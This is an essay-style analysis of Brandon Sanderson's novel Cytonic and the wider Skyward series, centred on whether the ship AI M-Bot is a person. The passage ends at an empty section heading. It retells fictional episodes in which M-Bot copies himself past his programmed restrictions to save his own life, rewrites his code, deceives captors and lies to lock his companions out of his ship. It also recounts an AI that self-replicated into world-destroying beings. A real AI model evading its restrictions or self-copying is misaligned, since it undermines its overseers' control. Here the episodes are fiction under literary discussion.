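# Brandon Sanderson's Cytonic and the personhood of its AI, M-Bot

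## The novel, its world and its plot

*Cytonic* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Brandon Sanderson, who is best known for the fantasy series *Mistborn* and *The Stormlight Archive*. Delacorte Press, an imprint of Random House Children's Books, published it in the United States on 23 November 2021. It is the third of the four *Skyward* novels, after *Skyward* (2018) and *Starsight* (2019) and before *Defiant* (2023). Its heroine, a young fighter pilot, crosses into another dimension with M-Bot, the AI that used to run her starship and is now housed in a small hovering drone. A good part of the book concerns what kind of being he is. The monsters of that dimension turn out to be descended from an AI.

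American bookshops sell the novel as young adult fiction. Brightly's *Cytonic by Brandon Sanderson* lists it as 432 pages long and intended for ages 12 and up. In Britain it is sold as adult fiction. In *Why is Kelsier in Fortnite?*, a 2021 update for his readers, Sanderson explained that many of his books "kind of ride that line" and that his British publisher chose the adult list.

### The setting

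Spensa Nightshade, the narrator, grew up on Detritus, a barren planet inside a shell of orbital debris. A colony of humans there has spent decades fighting off aliens they call the Krell. In *Skyward*, Spensa trains as a pilot, finds a wrecked ship of unknown make in a cave and repairs it with a friend's help. The ship's AI wakes with most of his memory gone and introduces himself as M-Bot. By the end of that novel, Spensa has discovered that the Krell are jailers working for the Superiority, the alien government that confines humans to Detritus and forbids AI.

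Spensa is a cytonic, a being with psychic powers who can teleport and speak mind to mind. (Sanderson also uses the word for the powers.) Superiority ships travel faster than light by carrying cytonic slugs, and Spensa's pet, Doomslug, is one of these slugs. When cytonics teleport, they pass through the nowhere, a dimension outside ordinary space. The delvers, who live there, are identical minds hostile to everything unlike them. A single delver can destroy a planet when it enters ordinary space.

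In *Starsight*, Spensa goes undercover on a Superiority space station of the same name and makes friends there. Winzik, an ambitious official, plans to use the delvers as a weapon, and his human agent Brade summons one. Spensa persuades it to spare the station, but Winzik then seizes power anyway. His people take M-Bot's ship apart while M-Bot moves his mind into the drone. *Cytonic* begins with Spensa in front of a portal, on the run from Winzik's soldiers.

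### The plot

According to SuperSummary's *Cytonic*, the delver Spensa won over at Starsight begs her for help and directs her to the Path of Elders, a series of ancient portals that store memories of the early history of cytonics. Although she has a way home, Spensa sends Doomslug towards Detritus and throws herself into the nowhere.

Spensa and M-Bot land in the belt, a region of drifting landmasses around the lightburst, which is the sphere of light where the delvers live, at the centre of the nowhere. M-Bot is furious with her for leaving him behind on Starsight. People in the belt gradually forget who they are unless they have reality ashes, a silvery dust. Spensa has some because her father's old pilot's pin, which has turned up in her pocket, produces it. Pirates capture her almost at once. Chet Starfinder, a moustached explorer who has lost nearly all his memories in 170 years there,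 rescues her while riding a dinosaur-like animal.

At the first portal, Spensa learns that energy leaking out of the nowhere made the first cytonics, long before there were delvers. She is overjoyed, because she had feared that she was a kind of monster. Then she tries to steal a ship from a pirate crew, gets caught, and ends up working for the crew's captain, Peg. Peg offers her a ship and passage to the second portal if she fights the pirates' champion. The champion is Hesho, a fox-like alien she had believed dead, and he no longer knows her. Her victory unites most of the pirate factions, and together they take Surehold, the Superiority's base in the belt. Meanwhile, Winzik has agreed to round up every cytonic in exchange for the delvers' service.

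The delvers offer Spensa a truce if she leaves the Path, and Peg offers her a home, but she continues along it. At the portal inside Surehold she discovers that the delvers descend from an AI that the nowhere's energy brought to life, and Chet confesses that he is a delver, the one she changed. At the last portal she sees how that AI, grieving for the man it had lost, deleted its memories and copied itself thousands of times.

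A hundred enemy starfighters close in, and Chet and M-Bot sacrifice themselves to hold them off. Doomslug, who has been disguised as the pin, hides Spensa near the lightburst. Spensa walks into it, merges with what remains of Chet, and steps out into a cavern on Detritus. M-Bot survives in the nowhere without a body, and Spensa promises to bring him back.

### How Sanderson came to write it

Sanderson invented Jason Write, the man the AI mourned, long before Spensa. Write first appeared in "Defending Elysium", a story Sanderson wrote in longhand on a beach near Monterey, California, in late 2001 or early 2002, before he had sold a book. In *Annotation- Defending Elysium*, Sanderson says he was working night shifts at a hotel, had finished about a dozen novels, and had been rejected by every graduate school he had tried. He started with a character who had a deep past and was also a secret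 agent for the phone company, and he packed in as many ideas as the length would hold. To get honest opinions, he submitted the story under a pseudonym to *The Leading Edge*, the magazine where he worked. One of his best friends, not knowing Sanderson had written it, spent an hour telling him about it.

He left that universe alone for about fifteen years. In a preface to the story's digital reissue, which BingeBooks carries, Sanderson explains that he had wanted to establish himself as a fantasy novelist first. Late in 2017 he withdrew a novel, *The Apocalypse Guard*, because he didn't think it was good enough, and he owed his publisher, Delacorte, a replacement quickly. He had an idea about humans on what amounted to a prison planet who didn't know why they were there. It fitted "Defending Elysium", in which the universe isn't ready for humans to be let loose on it. Both stories also depend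 on people who are themselves the source of faster-than-light travel. *Skyward* came from combining the two.

Sanderson briefly explains Jason's return in the preface. While working on *Cytonic*, he felt it was time to talk about Jason and how his story related to Spensa's, and he hoped *Skyward* readers would discover where their series had started. Readers can follow the novel without the older story, because Spensa learns what she has to know about Jason through the portals. Still, the novel's earliest history comes from work that predates Sanderson's career.

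*Cytonic* is the third book in a series that Sanderson first announced as a trilogy. According to *Skyward Three Update! (and other tidbits)*, a September 2020 report on the fan site 17th Shard, he fully outlined the series only while writing *Starsight*, and then decided that it needed four books, a standalone opener followed by a trilogy. He knew he would be writing the third book straight after *Rhythm of War*, a very long *Stormlight* novel, and wanted a change. So he reworked the outline to make the book "more of an isolated fun adventure", as he put it in a December progress report quoted in 17th Shard's *Skyward Three Update #2*. He called it a "little bit of a diversion" from the main story, with lower stakes and a focus on Spensa.

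That description suits the middle of the book, with its pirates, duels and amnesiac explorer, but it suits the end less well. Spensa comes home knowing where the delvers came from and what they fear, and the war with the Superiority now depends on the delvers.

Readers waited two years for *Cytonic*. In December 2018 Sanderson expected to write it in 2020 and publish it in spring 2021, because *Rhythm of War* would occupy him until then. A year later he said only that 2021 was "likely", according to Coppermind's *Cytonic (book)*. Sanderson (2020) writes in *State of the Sanderson 2020* that he began work in earnest on 18 September that year and took a break in early October to revise a novella. By December he had written 62,000 words of a planned 90,000 to 100,000. Delacorte had agreed to release the book around Christmas 2021 if he kept to a tight schedule that left about two months for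 revision, with spring 2022 as the fallback. He finished the draft in January 2021.

The pandemic, with its paper shortages and printing delays, also helped push the book towards the end of 2021. It doesn't seem to have slowed the writing, as Sanderson reported that a year at home without book tours had made him productive and that he had met all his deadlines. Most of the wait came from the other books queued ahead of this one.

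The novel's working title was *Nowhere*, until the publisher judged that it would put off part of the audience. Sanderson settled on *Cytonic* because he thought the book was really about Spensa and her powers. Early in 2020 he also planned to alternate Spensa's viewpoint with another character's. He never announced whose, and fans first guessed Jorgen Weight, Spensa's flight leader and love interest. By December, the fan site 17th Shard was wondering whether it might be M-Bot. Sanderson dropped the plan. M-Bot's main question is whether he has an inner life, and the reader has to judge that from what he says and does in front of Spensa.

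### The series since *Cytonic*

Instead of the second viewpoint, Sanderson planned three novellas with Janci Patterson, a novelist friend with whom he had already written a children's book. *Starsight* had followed Spensa alone, as the third novel would, and Sanderson worried that the story would feel cut off from the other pilots. The novellas stay with those pilots while Spensa is in the nowhere. Penguin Random House's *Delacorte Press and Listening Library to Publish Brandon Sanderson’s Skyward Flight Novellas* lists *Sunreach* for 28 September 2021, *ReDawn* for 26 October and *Evershore* for 28 December. They follow, in turn, the human pilot FM, the alien cytonic Alanik, and Jorgen. Zeno Agency's announcement of the British editions said that the books were being published in the order of events, which puts *Cytonic* third of the four. Readers who go straight from *Starsight* to *Cytonic*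 therefore meet some surprises in the last pages, including Jorgen in an admiral's uniform.

In late 2020, Sanderson expected to write *Defiant* in the second half of 2021 and publish it by the summer of 2022. It came out in November 2023 and concluded the story of the war with the Superiority.

The setting continues after the war in *Riftwake*, a sequel series that opened on 1 September 2026 with *Blightfall*, by Sanderson and Patterson, according to Winter Is Coming's *Everything to know about Blightfall, the new Skyward book from Brandon Sanderson* (2026). The same guide points readers to *Tailored Realities*, a collection of Sanderson's short fiction, for "Defending Elysium". Patterson writes *Riftwake*, while Sanderson advises and edits, as Winter Is Coming's *Stormlight hiatus, Mistborn Era 3 and Elantris sequels* reported. Universal Television has held the screen rights since 2020.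 Jed Whedon and Maurissa Tancharoen, who ran Marvel's *Agents of S.H.I.E.L.D.*, are developing a pilot. *科幻影集《Skyward》試播集開發有譜 布蘭登·山德森曝新進度* (方, 2026) reports that family matters delayed them by about three months, that they have now submitted a new pitch, and that Sanderson is to write one scene himself.

*Blightfall* begins roughly a month after the war. Arturo Mendez, a pilot with a minor role in the earlier books, now leads Spensa's old flight, and he shares the narration with Sadie Chay, its least experienced member. They escort a team of diplomats to a human colony that lost touch with everyone else long ago. An ambush kills half the party, and the survivors hide in a forest where some of the trees are animals.

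Artificial minds seem to have a place in the new series too. The Bookish Elf's *Blightfall* (2026) describes the antagonist as "an intelligence" that somebody asked to save something. She carried out what she thought was the best solution, and the lack of gratitude baffles her. The review doesn't call her an AI, but the blog FanFiAddict filed its own review, Swardstrom's *Blightfall (Riftwake #1) by Brandon Sanderson and Janci Patterson* (2026), under both "Artificial Intelligence" and "Sentient Spaceship".

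## M-Bot: from simulated feelings to his own choices

In *Skyward*, the first book of the series, M-Bot claims that his "personality" is only a front that his subroutines put up, as Lightspine (2019), a reader posting on 17th Shard, recalls in *M-Bot and Figments. Is he one?* He says the front is good design because a ship that seems to have a personality is more natural and comfortable to use.

His behaviour in that book fits the denial fairly well, since he mostly follows the last order anyone gave him. He remembers only the name, face and final command of his former pilot, Commander Spears. According to Coppermind's *Spears*, M-Bot was to lie low, "take stock, don't get into any fights, and wait for me here". Spears had gone to Detritus to look for taynix, slugs like Doomslug. He switched M-Bot off there 172 years before Spensa found the AI, and never came back. M-Bot no longer knows why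 they went, and thinks he is a survey machine whose job is to find mushrooms. At the end of *Starsight*, Jorgen finds hundreds of taynix in a cavern full of mushrooms, so the job may have made more sense than it seemed to.

When Spensa tries to persuade M-Bot that he can fight, he refuses and cites his order to hide. With his pilot gone, he has no purpose, and he clings to the order even though it no longer makes sense. Spensa tells him to become someone new, and he answers, "Do you have any idea how hard that is?" (quoted in SuperSummary). Later he calls himself "broken". Finally he shuts himself down because he has worked out that Spensa will end up in a battle if she keeps flying him.

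M-Bot returns for the climax, when Spensa has crashed in a damaged fighter and her old instructor, Cobb, flies him to her. M-Bot explains that he never switched off completely and heard her calling for help. According to SuperSummary, he then rewrote some of his code to make her his pilot in place of the dead man. His first big decision is therefore to give himself a new master, though Spensa does defend him against everyone else. When the admiral of the Defiant Defense Force, the human colony's military, tries to claim him as its property, Spensa warns her that M-Bot will fry his own systems if anyone inspects him without permission.

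### What he can't do

*Starsight* opens six months later with M-Bot chatting through a dogfight. In the chapters the publisher put online as Sanderson's *Sneak Peek*, M-Bot admits that he probably likes humans only because of his programming, but adds that this is no different from the instinct that makes a mother bird love her ugly chicks. The joke contains a decent argument. Nobody thinks an animal's attachment is fake because it evolved, so the fact that M-Bot's attachment was programmed doesn't prove that it is fake. The comparison leaves open whether he feels anything at all.

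He is also quick to rank himself above simpler machines. He wonders aloud whether the automatic guns around Detritus feel fulfilled now that they finally have something to shoot at. When Spensa asks if he is jealous, he says that the guns have only basic targeting functions, and that envying them would be like her being jealous of a rat. He is less sure about himself, and spends the novel asking "Am I alive?", as two of Sanderson's beta readers note in their *Full Spoiler Review* (Whitney and Vest, 2021).

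The two limits on M-Bot that matter most to the plot are that he can't fly himself and can't copy himself. Galactic law forbids ships from piloting themselves, and Spensa observes that even M-Bot is "severely limited in what he could do on his own". He can plot a safe course past thousands of armed platforms without help from the colony's mathematicians, and in combat he reads out speeds and angles so that Spensa needn't look at her instruments while she steers. M-Bot assumes that Spears imposed the limits, and Coppermind infers that Spears knew AI could be dangerous.

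Lightspine suspected something worse, that M-Bot's makers wanted him to believe he wasn't sentient. In the post, Lightspine goes on to theorize that M-Bot is a captured alien with a wiped memory, which isn't the explanation *Cytonic* gives. The initial suspicion fits the book better. According to TV Tropes, one character guesses that M-Bot was already sapient, or very nearly so, and that his programming only held him back.

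M-Bot mentions a third limit in passing in *Starsight*, when he tells Spensa that he is being honest with her "mostly because I'm programmed to be incapable of lying". In *Skyward*, he was frightened to discover that people lie, because he can't act sensibly on false data. He can't mean his claim about lying quite literally, since he goes on to spend weeks disguised as another pilot's ship, but it is relevant to the end of *Cytonic*.

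Spensa is fond of M-Bot in these chapters but careless with him. He can leave the hangar only as a voice in her bracelet, so he has to ask her to take him along, and she mutes him when he starts telling the admiral about her latest stunt. She remembers the one time he was silent for five minutes as "pure bliss". She isn't cruel, and he teases her back, but she treats him the way people treat a gadget. After Brade exposes her as a human, Spensa hyperjumps home to defend Detritus and leaves M-Bot on Starsight, unable to fly after her.

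By the time Spensa gets back to M-Bot, Winzik's people have wrecked the ship. M-Bot is now in the little spy drone he had helped her build from a cleaning robot. SuperSummary's *Starsight* explains that he secretly copied himself into it, getting past his restrictions "one line of code at a time". In *Skyward* he had rewritten himself to serve someone, but this time he broke a rule to save his own life, without being told to. He has lost his body, and in the drone he thinks slowly and slurs his words until he reaches the portal.

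### The quarrel in the jungle

The first chapter of *Cytonic* went online two months before the book, in Sanderson's *Preview Cytonic, Book 3 in Brandon Sanderson’s Skyward Series* (2021). Spensa and M-Bot tumble out of a stone wall into a jungle, and she immediately takes stock of what she has, listing him together with her gun: "M-Bot looked fine, and I still had my stolen energy rifle." As she starts to plan a base camp, M-Bot floats closer and tells her he is angry. She says she is too and starts complaining about Brade, so he has to explain that he is angry at her.

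Then he corrects himself, saying that what he feels "is not real anger" but "just a synthetic representation of emotion", which his processors create to give humans a realistic approximation of something. He breaks off before saying what, stammers, shouts "Gah!" and begins to buzz back and forth as if pacing. "I don't care anymore if the emotions are fake," he tells her. He says she abandoned him and they tore his ship apart. At the word "ship" he stops in mid-air, says "my body" instead, and sinks almost to the ground.

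Spensa apologises to M-Bot, who is mourning his body, then asks, "can we have this conversation later?" On the first page of *Starsight*, he teased her for asking, "Can we talk about this later?" and explained that when humans say "later" they mean "sometime after now that is more convenient to me". In *Cytonic*, she goes on to ask whether his drone has any sensors, and he tells her she has never cared about him. She answers that they are soldiers, and soldiers have to make hard decisions. He shouts that she is the soldier, and he is a survey AI who looks for mushrooms. He hadn't wanted to enter the portal, and she pulled him in. Something in the jungle roars at the noise, and M-Bot flies off among the trees, sobbing.

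The disclaimer isn't evidence of whether M-Bot feels anything. Someone presumably wrote it into him, along with the talk about subroutines in *Skyward*, and he would recite it whether he had feelings or not. The outburst is no better as evidence, because anyone who set out to build a realistic approximation of anger would include shouting, and might well include a voice that breaks down halfway through a technical explanation. M-Bot doesn't withdraw the claim that his routines simulate his emotions. A reader can be certain only that the anger is convincing, and the routines are meant to convince people.

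Two details slightly favor the view that the feeling is real. According to the disclaimer, the emotions exist for the benefit of humans, yet this one does the only human present no good. It wrecks her planning, gives away their position, and continues after he has left her. This is limited evidence, since she can still hear him crying as he goes, and a simulation could run without an audience. Also, when he says "What I feel is not real anger," he already grants that he feels something.

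More important, I think he stops waiting for the question to be settled before he complains.

Spensa did leave M-Bot and drag him through the portal, so his grievances are accurate whatever is going on inside him. He can only have been wronged if he is a someone, and Spensa doesn't hesitate to treat him as one. She tells him that she would be angry in his place, and once he has gone she calls into the trees that she will apologise and let him have the first insult. Sitting alone, she reflects that M-Bot "wasn't the only one with a lot of powerful emotions". Although she had been treating him as equipment out of habit, she never argues that he is equipment.

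### Living with the anger

Over a few hundred pages, Sanderson shows M-Bot behaving like someone with feelings, but he never supplies a test that would prove those feelings real. M-Bot returns in time to help Chet free Spensa from the pirates who captured her, but he hasn't got over the events of Starsight. While a beast chases the three of them along the edge of a landmass, he tries to discuss his emotions with Spensa, who is too busy running to reply. Later, he hits her on the head with his grabber arm in frustration, according to Coppermind's chapter summaries.

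M-Bot's quarrel with Spensa takes up much of his story. He eventually learns, as Whitney puts it in the review with Vest, that you can forgive someone and still be mad at them. This mixture is more persuasive evidence of real feeling than his shouting. If he were angry only to get an apology from Spensa, he could have stopped when she apologised, and if forgiving her only meant resetting a value, no anger should be left. A clever enough program could imitate the mixture, but it would have to keep track of what she did, what she has said about it since, and how much he still minds, and it is then hard to say what the imitation lacks.

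He also develops tastes that have no practical use. He takes a liking to cacti, and at one point announces that he needs a "cactus break". Nobody assigned him this interest, unlike his old job of cataloguing mushrooms for a dead man.

The drone makes much of this possible. As a ship, M-Bot waited in a cave until somebody came, and as a voice on a bracelet, he went wherever Spensa did. Now he can leave in the middle of an argument. Whitney and Vest see the smaller body as a gain because he can dart off whenever he likes and grow in ways that the ship would have prevented. He also has arms, which he enjoys. He complains, though, that he isn't enthused by his "first experiments in self-determination", because his chronometer shows how much of the time he has spent "lost, pouting, or being chased by interdimensional monsters".

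The body looks small and harmless, so he can also use it to deceive people. When Peg's pirates catch Spensa trying to steal a ship, M-Bot pretends to be an ordinary cleaning drone. Spensa backs him up by telling Peg that she used illegal programs on the drone to hack into the ship. To keep up this story, he has to act like the mindless machine he used to say he was.

When M-Bot first flies a starship himself, he overcomes one of his two old limits. He had been part of a starship for at least 172 years and could calculate almost any manoeuvre, but a pilot had always done the flying. The blogger Licklider writes that Sanderson allows M-Bot to fail so that he can rebuild his identity from the ground up. M-Bot's earlier competence was little evidence that he was a person, since a navigation system can be excellent at its work without being one. When he flies for himself, the mistakes are his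 own, and so is whatever he learns from them. Licklider also notes that M-Bot gets round his parameters and subroutines for his own ends, and that Sanderson does this without turning him into the usual AI that becomes intelligent and then evil.

### The last flight

After Spensa wins her duel, Peg gives her the pirates' best ship and Spensa uploads M-Bot to it, so he is a starship again when they try to reach the lightburst. The delvers send out about a hundred fighters and replace each one Spensa destroys. Hesho launches M-Bot's old drone as a decoy, with a copy of M-Bot inside, and many of the delvers chase it until they destroy it. Chet gives himself up to draw others away. Then ten thousand more ships emerge and form a wall across Spensa's path.

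They land on Doomslug's advice, and the slug disguises the ship as a boulder. According to Coppermind's summary of the chapter, M-Bot then falsely tells Spensa that there are two taynix outside. Once she, Hesho and Doomslug have climbed out, he locks the ship behind them. Spensa realises what he intends and promises to come back for him somehow. He takes off, and the delvers chase and destroy him within moments. They believe Spensa was on board, so they leave.

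There is a good case for calling this a free act. Nobody orders him to do it, and he makes sure nobody can stop him with an order. He lies, though he once said he couldn't, and he flies alone, which his makers or his pilot had tried to prevent. Counting the copy in the drone, the whole escape depends on things his programming used to rule out. He also goes against Spears's command to hide and stay out of fights, which he had obeyed for so long, by leaving an excellent hiding place to attract every enemy in sight. Vest connects the decision to the quarrel, arguing that M-Bot is willing to be bait because he has come to terms with Spensa's leaving him on Starsight. He has now made the same kind of choice she did, in a hurry and without asking the other person.

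M-Bot's sacrifice can also be read less comfortably, as roughly what one would expect of a well-designed ship. He rewrote his code in *Skyward* to make Spensa his pilot, and now he gives himself up to save her. He has said that he probably likes humans because he is programmed to. This is also the second book in a row in which he loses his body while Spensa gets away. On this reading, he has exchanged one owner for another, and the affection between them only makes him easier to sacrifice. Even Vest, who cried over the scene, wants him back because he is Spensa's "sidekick and she needs her sidekick".

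M-Bot's programming alone doesn't settle whether his choices are his own, because Spensa's upbringing raises a similar question about hers. She grew up on her grandmother's stories of heroes in a colony that despised cowards, and in *Skyward* she tried to ram her ship into a bomb to save everyone else. Her upbringing explains a lot about that choice, but it was still hers. The same reasoning should apply to M-Bot, particularly since he spends most of *Cytonic* telling his supposed owner what he thinks of her. He also resented being left behind when she went to save her planet, which a machine that simply put its pilot first would have had no reason to do.

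The worry that a machine is being treated as expendable applies more to the decoy drone than to M-Bot, who chose his own flight. The drone carries a copy of him, and his friends send it out to be shot at. If M-Bot is a person, the copy might be one too, depending on how much of him it contains. It is much less clear whether anyone in the drone had a choice about going.

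## The delvers, Chet and the ban on AI

M-Bot is an illegal machine, and nobody on Detritus can tell him why. The closest the colony has to a witness is Spensa's grandmother, Gran-Gran, who was a little girl before the crash that stranded their people there. In the opening chapters of *Starsight*, she recalls hearing of programs that could think and talk like people, "but they had been forbidden". She doesn't say who forbade them or what they had done. The other pilots are uneasy around M-Bot but put up with him because he is useful.

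The Superiority takes the ban seriously enough to fight at a disadvantage. Its law forbids ships to pilot themselves, so distant aliens have to use faster-than-light signals to steer the drones that attack Detritus. Those signals travel through the nowhere, where Spensa can hear them, so she reacts to an order before the drone does. An AI pilot would have no orders for her to overhear, so she owes part of her reputation as an ace to the ban.

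Readers finished *Starsight* believing that delvers hate AI, though those chapters give no reason for it. Necessary Eagle put the puzzle first in *Unanswered questions at the end of Starsight (spoilers duh)*, writing, "There's nothing cytonic about robots... is there?" Others replied that AIs use cytonic processors. One thought that M-Bot sends millions of faster-than-light signals a second, which a delver would hear as noise. Another wondered whether people had feared that delvers would take AIs over. That would explain why M-Bot couldn't fly or copy himself, but the same reader said it might be "just the traditional AI fears".

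The noise theory fits other details in the series. According to TV Tropes, a computer needs cytonic circuitry to think fast enough to be a true AI, and cytonic signals cause delvers pain. According to Coppermind, delvers that have crossed into ordinary space can also hear radio, and they go after the strongest source nearby. During the second of the setting's three Human Wars, humans built bases on obscure planets, including Detritus, hoping to summon delvers and use them as weapons. Thirteen came and destroyed world after world over the next few decades before fading away one by one. The Superiority and the human enclaves drastically cut their use of cytonics and wireless communication. A ban on thinking machines would be a similar precaution.

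Spensa learns why the precautions exist when engineers recover an old recording from one of the platforms around Detritus. In it, a frightened man reports that the delver "has heard our communications, and followed them to us". As the crews die, their commanders switch the defences to autonomous mode, and the guns fire at the delver with the planet's own people in the line of fire.

There is some reason to distrust the Superiority's motives. According to TV Tropes, it rules by controlling safe faster-than-light travel, and it spread a story that taynix are dangerously venomous so that nobody would discover that the slugs were its hyperdrives. Necessary Eagle also asked whether the link between advanced cytonics and delvers might be propaganda, but the delvers are real, and Brade does summon one. More strangely, the Superiority polices noisy machines while flying its drones by a constant stream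 of signals through the nowhere.

### Jason Write's AI

Spensa pieces together the delvers' history at the portals. The first portal shows no delvers, and M-Bot's records date the earliest documented ones to the First Human War. At the second, an ancient cytonic woman speaks to Spensa across time and warns her that an advanced species made a "beast" that killed nearly all the cytonics who had gathered. She sends Spensa to look for the memories of Jason Write, who gave humanity faster-than-light travel and wrongly believed he was the first human cytonic.

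The third portal, inside Surehold, shows Jason entering the nowhere centuries earlier with a metallic sphere. The sphere holds an AI that he built from his dead wife's voice and memories. SuperSummary explains that the nowhere's energy then made the AI sapient, with emotions and a will of its own.

The AI had been able to feel for only a few days when Jason, its companion, died. At the last portal, Spensa watches what it did next. It deleted its memories so that it wouldn't know what it was missing, and locked its personality so that it could never again become able to grieve. Finally, it copied itself thousands of times so that it would never be alone. Because no time passes in the nowhere, the copies could expect to stay that way forever.

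Each decision is understandable in a mind that is a few days old and in agony, but together they meant that it couldn't finish mourning without its memories or grow up with its personality locked. The copies were poor company because none of them had anything to tell the others. Isolation is still the delvers' weakness, although there are thousands of them. Like the AI, Jason had responded to a death by making a copy, which was an unfortunate example if he did it because he couldn't bear to lose his wife.

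(Coppermind's account has several AIs grieving for Jason, whereas SuperSummary and TV Tropes describe a single one that multiplied.)

To stay identical, the delvers erase the memories of any delver that returns from the belt or ordinary space, because it has had experiences the others lack. Their fear of remembering their bereavement also affects everyone else in the nowhere, making people in the belt forget who they are. Hesho, for example, forgot his name and his empire. The delvers have no interest in ruling anyone. They attack ordinary space because things change there, and change could make them capable of grief again.

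Sanderson didn't have any of this in mind when he wrote "Defending Elysium". At the release party for *Starsight*, a reader asked him whether the delvers were new since Jason's time. Sanderson replied that they had existed without Jason's knowledge, and that he had basically added them while working on *Skyward* (quoted in Ooklidean Geometry, 2019, *the delver corpse wasn’t a corpse theory*). The first part of that answer is hard to reconcile with *Cytonic*, in which Jason's death creates them. Perhaps he was protecting the surprise or hadn't settled the details.

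### Chet

The delver that Spensa talked out of destroying Starsight hadn't known it was killing anyone. Delvers are so vast that they experience people as a painful buzzing, like that of insects. They also reflect the emotions they sense, so much of the hatred that cytonics felt from them was the cytonics' own. When Spensa made this delver understand that the insects were alive, it was horrified and left at once. Earlier in the same novel, she sees an expert on a Superiority news program describe the humans of Detritus as little more than insects, which others could kill without remorse, although he has had much better opportunities than the delver to find out that he is wrong.

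The other delvers soon made themselves immune to Spensa's appeal by reinterpreting it as a deliberate attack by invaders. They also turned on the delver she had changed, simply because it was now different from them. The changed delver took the human form of Commander Spears, M-Bot's lost pilot, to help her in the belt.

The real Spears was long dead. He had tried to escape through the lightburst before mastering hyperjumping, and the delvers consumed him. Chet rebuilt him from their collective memory and filled the gaps with traits from Spensa's mind, which is full of Gran-Gran's adventure stories. This explains the dinosaur, the moustache and a manner that Whitney and Vest compare to a mix of Indiana Jones and Phileas Fogg. Chet also made up the quest. The portals and their memories are real, but he called them the Path of Elders because it sounded like something from a story. He later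 admits that a random stranger would have been a less suspicious guide than M-Bot's missing pilot.

M-Bot notices that Chet arrived in the nowhere at about the time M-Bot's ship crashed on Detritus, and Chet produces a uniform patch with the name SPEARS on it. Yet Chet insists that he would never have kept an AI. The real Spears did keep one, so this conviction seems more likely to have come from the delvers, who are terrified of what they used to be. If so, Chet shares the general prejudice against AI without realizing that it applies to him. He keeps up the disguise until Jason's memory at Surehold makes him break down and confess.

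Chet is the closest thing in the novel to a controlled experiment, because he began as exactly the same mind as every other delver, with the same deleted past and locked personality. Then one person got through to him, and he spent weeks with companions, having experiences that nobody erased. In the battle for Surehold, when the other delvers try to destroy Spensa by stripping away her identity, he saves her by giving her back her memories. Afterwards he asks her to stay and explore the nowhere with him. The AI thought it had locked its personality permanently, but kindness can evidently undo the lock.

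A sceptic could answer that hardly anything about Chet is his own. His face is that of Spears, a dead man, and he got his taste in heroes and his courage from Spensa. The delvers offer a comparison near the end, when they send out a hundred fighters flown by emotionless duplicates of him. The duplicates share the appearance he took from Spears but lack the qualities that made him worth knowing. After Chet gives up his body, the delvers overwhelm him and rewrite him to match themselves.

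They don't quite succeed. When Spensa walks into the lightburst and the delvers attack her, one of them hesitates. SuperSummary describes it as a delver carrying the courage she once gave Chet, which rewriting could not remove. TV Tropes takes it to be Chet himself. The difference matters less than it would with human beings, because only that courage still distinguishes him from the other delvers. Spensa seizes it, and the two merge.

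She then shares what it is like to live with grief. She has lost her father and a number of friends, and she remembers them and carries on. The delvers could dismiss her first appeal as a trick because it was about other people's lives. This one is harder to dismiss because they felt this grief before she did and have only hidden it. Her example also suggests that they needn't have hidden it. They gave up their past, their future and all variety to avoid pain, so they have good reason to dread someone who kept all three and survived. Her willingness to change sears the delvers, and they recoil, which opens a way out. She is using their pain to escape and isn't healing them yet.

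### Was the ban right?

People had reason to fear AI, because an AI became the worst danger in the galaxy. Whoever barred M-Bot from copying himself was also right to worry about that ability, since the delvers began with an AI that copied itself. If no one had ever built a thinking machine, the thirteen delvers would never have destroyed world after world.

The ban doesn't fit the rest of the history well. Jason's AI was a companion in a metal ball, and it became dangerous because it loved someone who died. It didn't fly a warship or disobey a pilot, so a law against self-piloting ships wouldn't have affected it. It woke up in the nowhere, so a narrower rule against taking AIs there might have been enough, as might a friend who stayed with it for the first few weeks. The Superiority exiles its criminals by pushing them through a portal into the nowhere, which would be a particularly bad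 way to get rid of an AI because it would send it to the place where Jason's AI woke up.

M-Bot provides the comparison that the lawmakers lacked. He too has lost people and a body, and new feelings overwhelm him in the nowhere. But he edits himself to get back to people, whereas Jason's AI edited itself so that it would never need anyone. He has Spensa to shout at, and he learns to live with his anger instead of deleting it. Two cases don't prove a rule, and M-Bot was already well over a century old while the other AI was new, but Sanderson does put them through similar shocks in very different company.

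The comparison fits less well if M-Bot was a person before he entered the nowhere. Chet says that an AI becomes truly sapient after weeks or years there. He is shocked at how quickly it happens to M-Bot, so he guesses that only programming had held M-Bot back. If he is right, an AI can become sapient in ordinary space, which strengthens the case for the Superiority's broader ban as a precaution. It also raises a more serious objection to the ban, which may forbid people who already exist.

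Even this possibility doesn't commit the novel to the view that computation alone produces a mind. Every true AI in the setting runs on cytonic circuitry, so M-Bot's thoughts already depended on the nowhere's physics when he was in his cave. Sanderson invented the force that wakes the AIs, and no real computer has anything like it. *Cytonic* offers an argument about what follows if an ordinary program has feelings, but none for or against the claim that one could.

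The invented force also makes Spensa and the machines relatives. In the first chapter, Spensa admits that when she touched the minds in the nowhere, she felt something that terrified her: "I felt kinship." She turns out to be right, since the energy that woke the AIs is also the source of her powers. It would be awkward for her to take comfort in that origin and then hold it against M-Bot.

### M-Bot and the delvers in *Defiant*

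M-Bot survives as a mind without a body by hiding among the delvers, according to SuperSummary's *Defiant*. They constantly blend their minds to check that they are all still the same, so he has to pass for one of them. He does this well enough to contact Spensa, and later to tell Jorgen that Brade has captured her. During the final battle he impersonates a delver and uses the same blending to spread doubts about Brade, who has killed Winzik and taken over the war.

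M-Bot also works out how to beat the delvers. Spensa now belongs to both dimensions and can force time into the nowhere, which would remove whatever protects the delvers from their buried grief. She could leave them frozen in agony forever. Instead, she separates from Chet and shows the delvers that he has healed by living with his pain. The Superiority's enslaved taynix, which have been supporting one another through a secret emotional network, comfort the delvers too, and the delvers start to recover. In *Cytonic*, Spensa had used much the same knowledge as a weapon, but it only drove them back.

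The delvers become gentle only gradually. When Brade orders the taynix killed, they are enraged and send drones across the galaxy to rescue every captive slug. They could not have felt this anger on someone else's behalf while they regarded every other being as noise. After the war, they and the taynix negotiate a treaty that limits hyperjumping. It deals with the old complaint about noise and treats both groups as having interests of their own.

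Spensa and Hesho had been building M-Bot a new ship before her capture. M-Bot instead makes one himself, by manifesting in ordinary space the way delvers do, and Spensa flies it in her last fight with Brade. Chet creates a human body and begins learning to live as a person. M-Bot and Chet both join the flight that Spensa is to lead after the war, mapping dangerous planets and trying to find out why Earth disappeared.

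## Reviews of the book, and Sanderson's later remarks on AI

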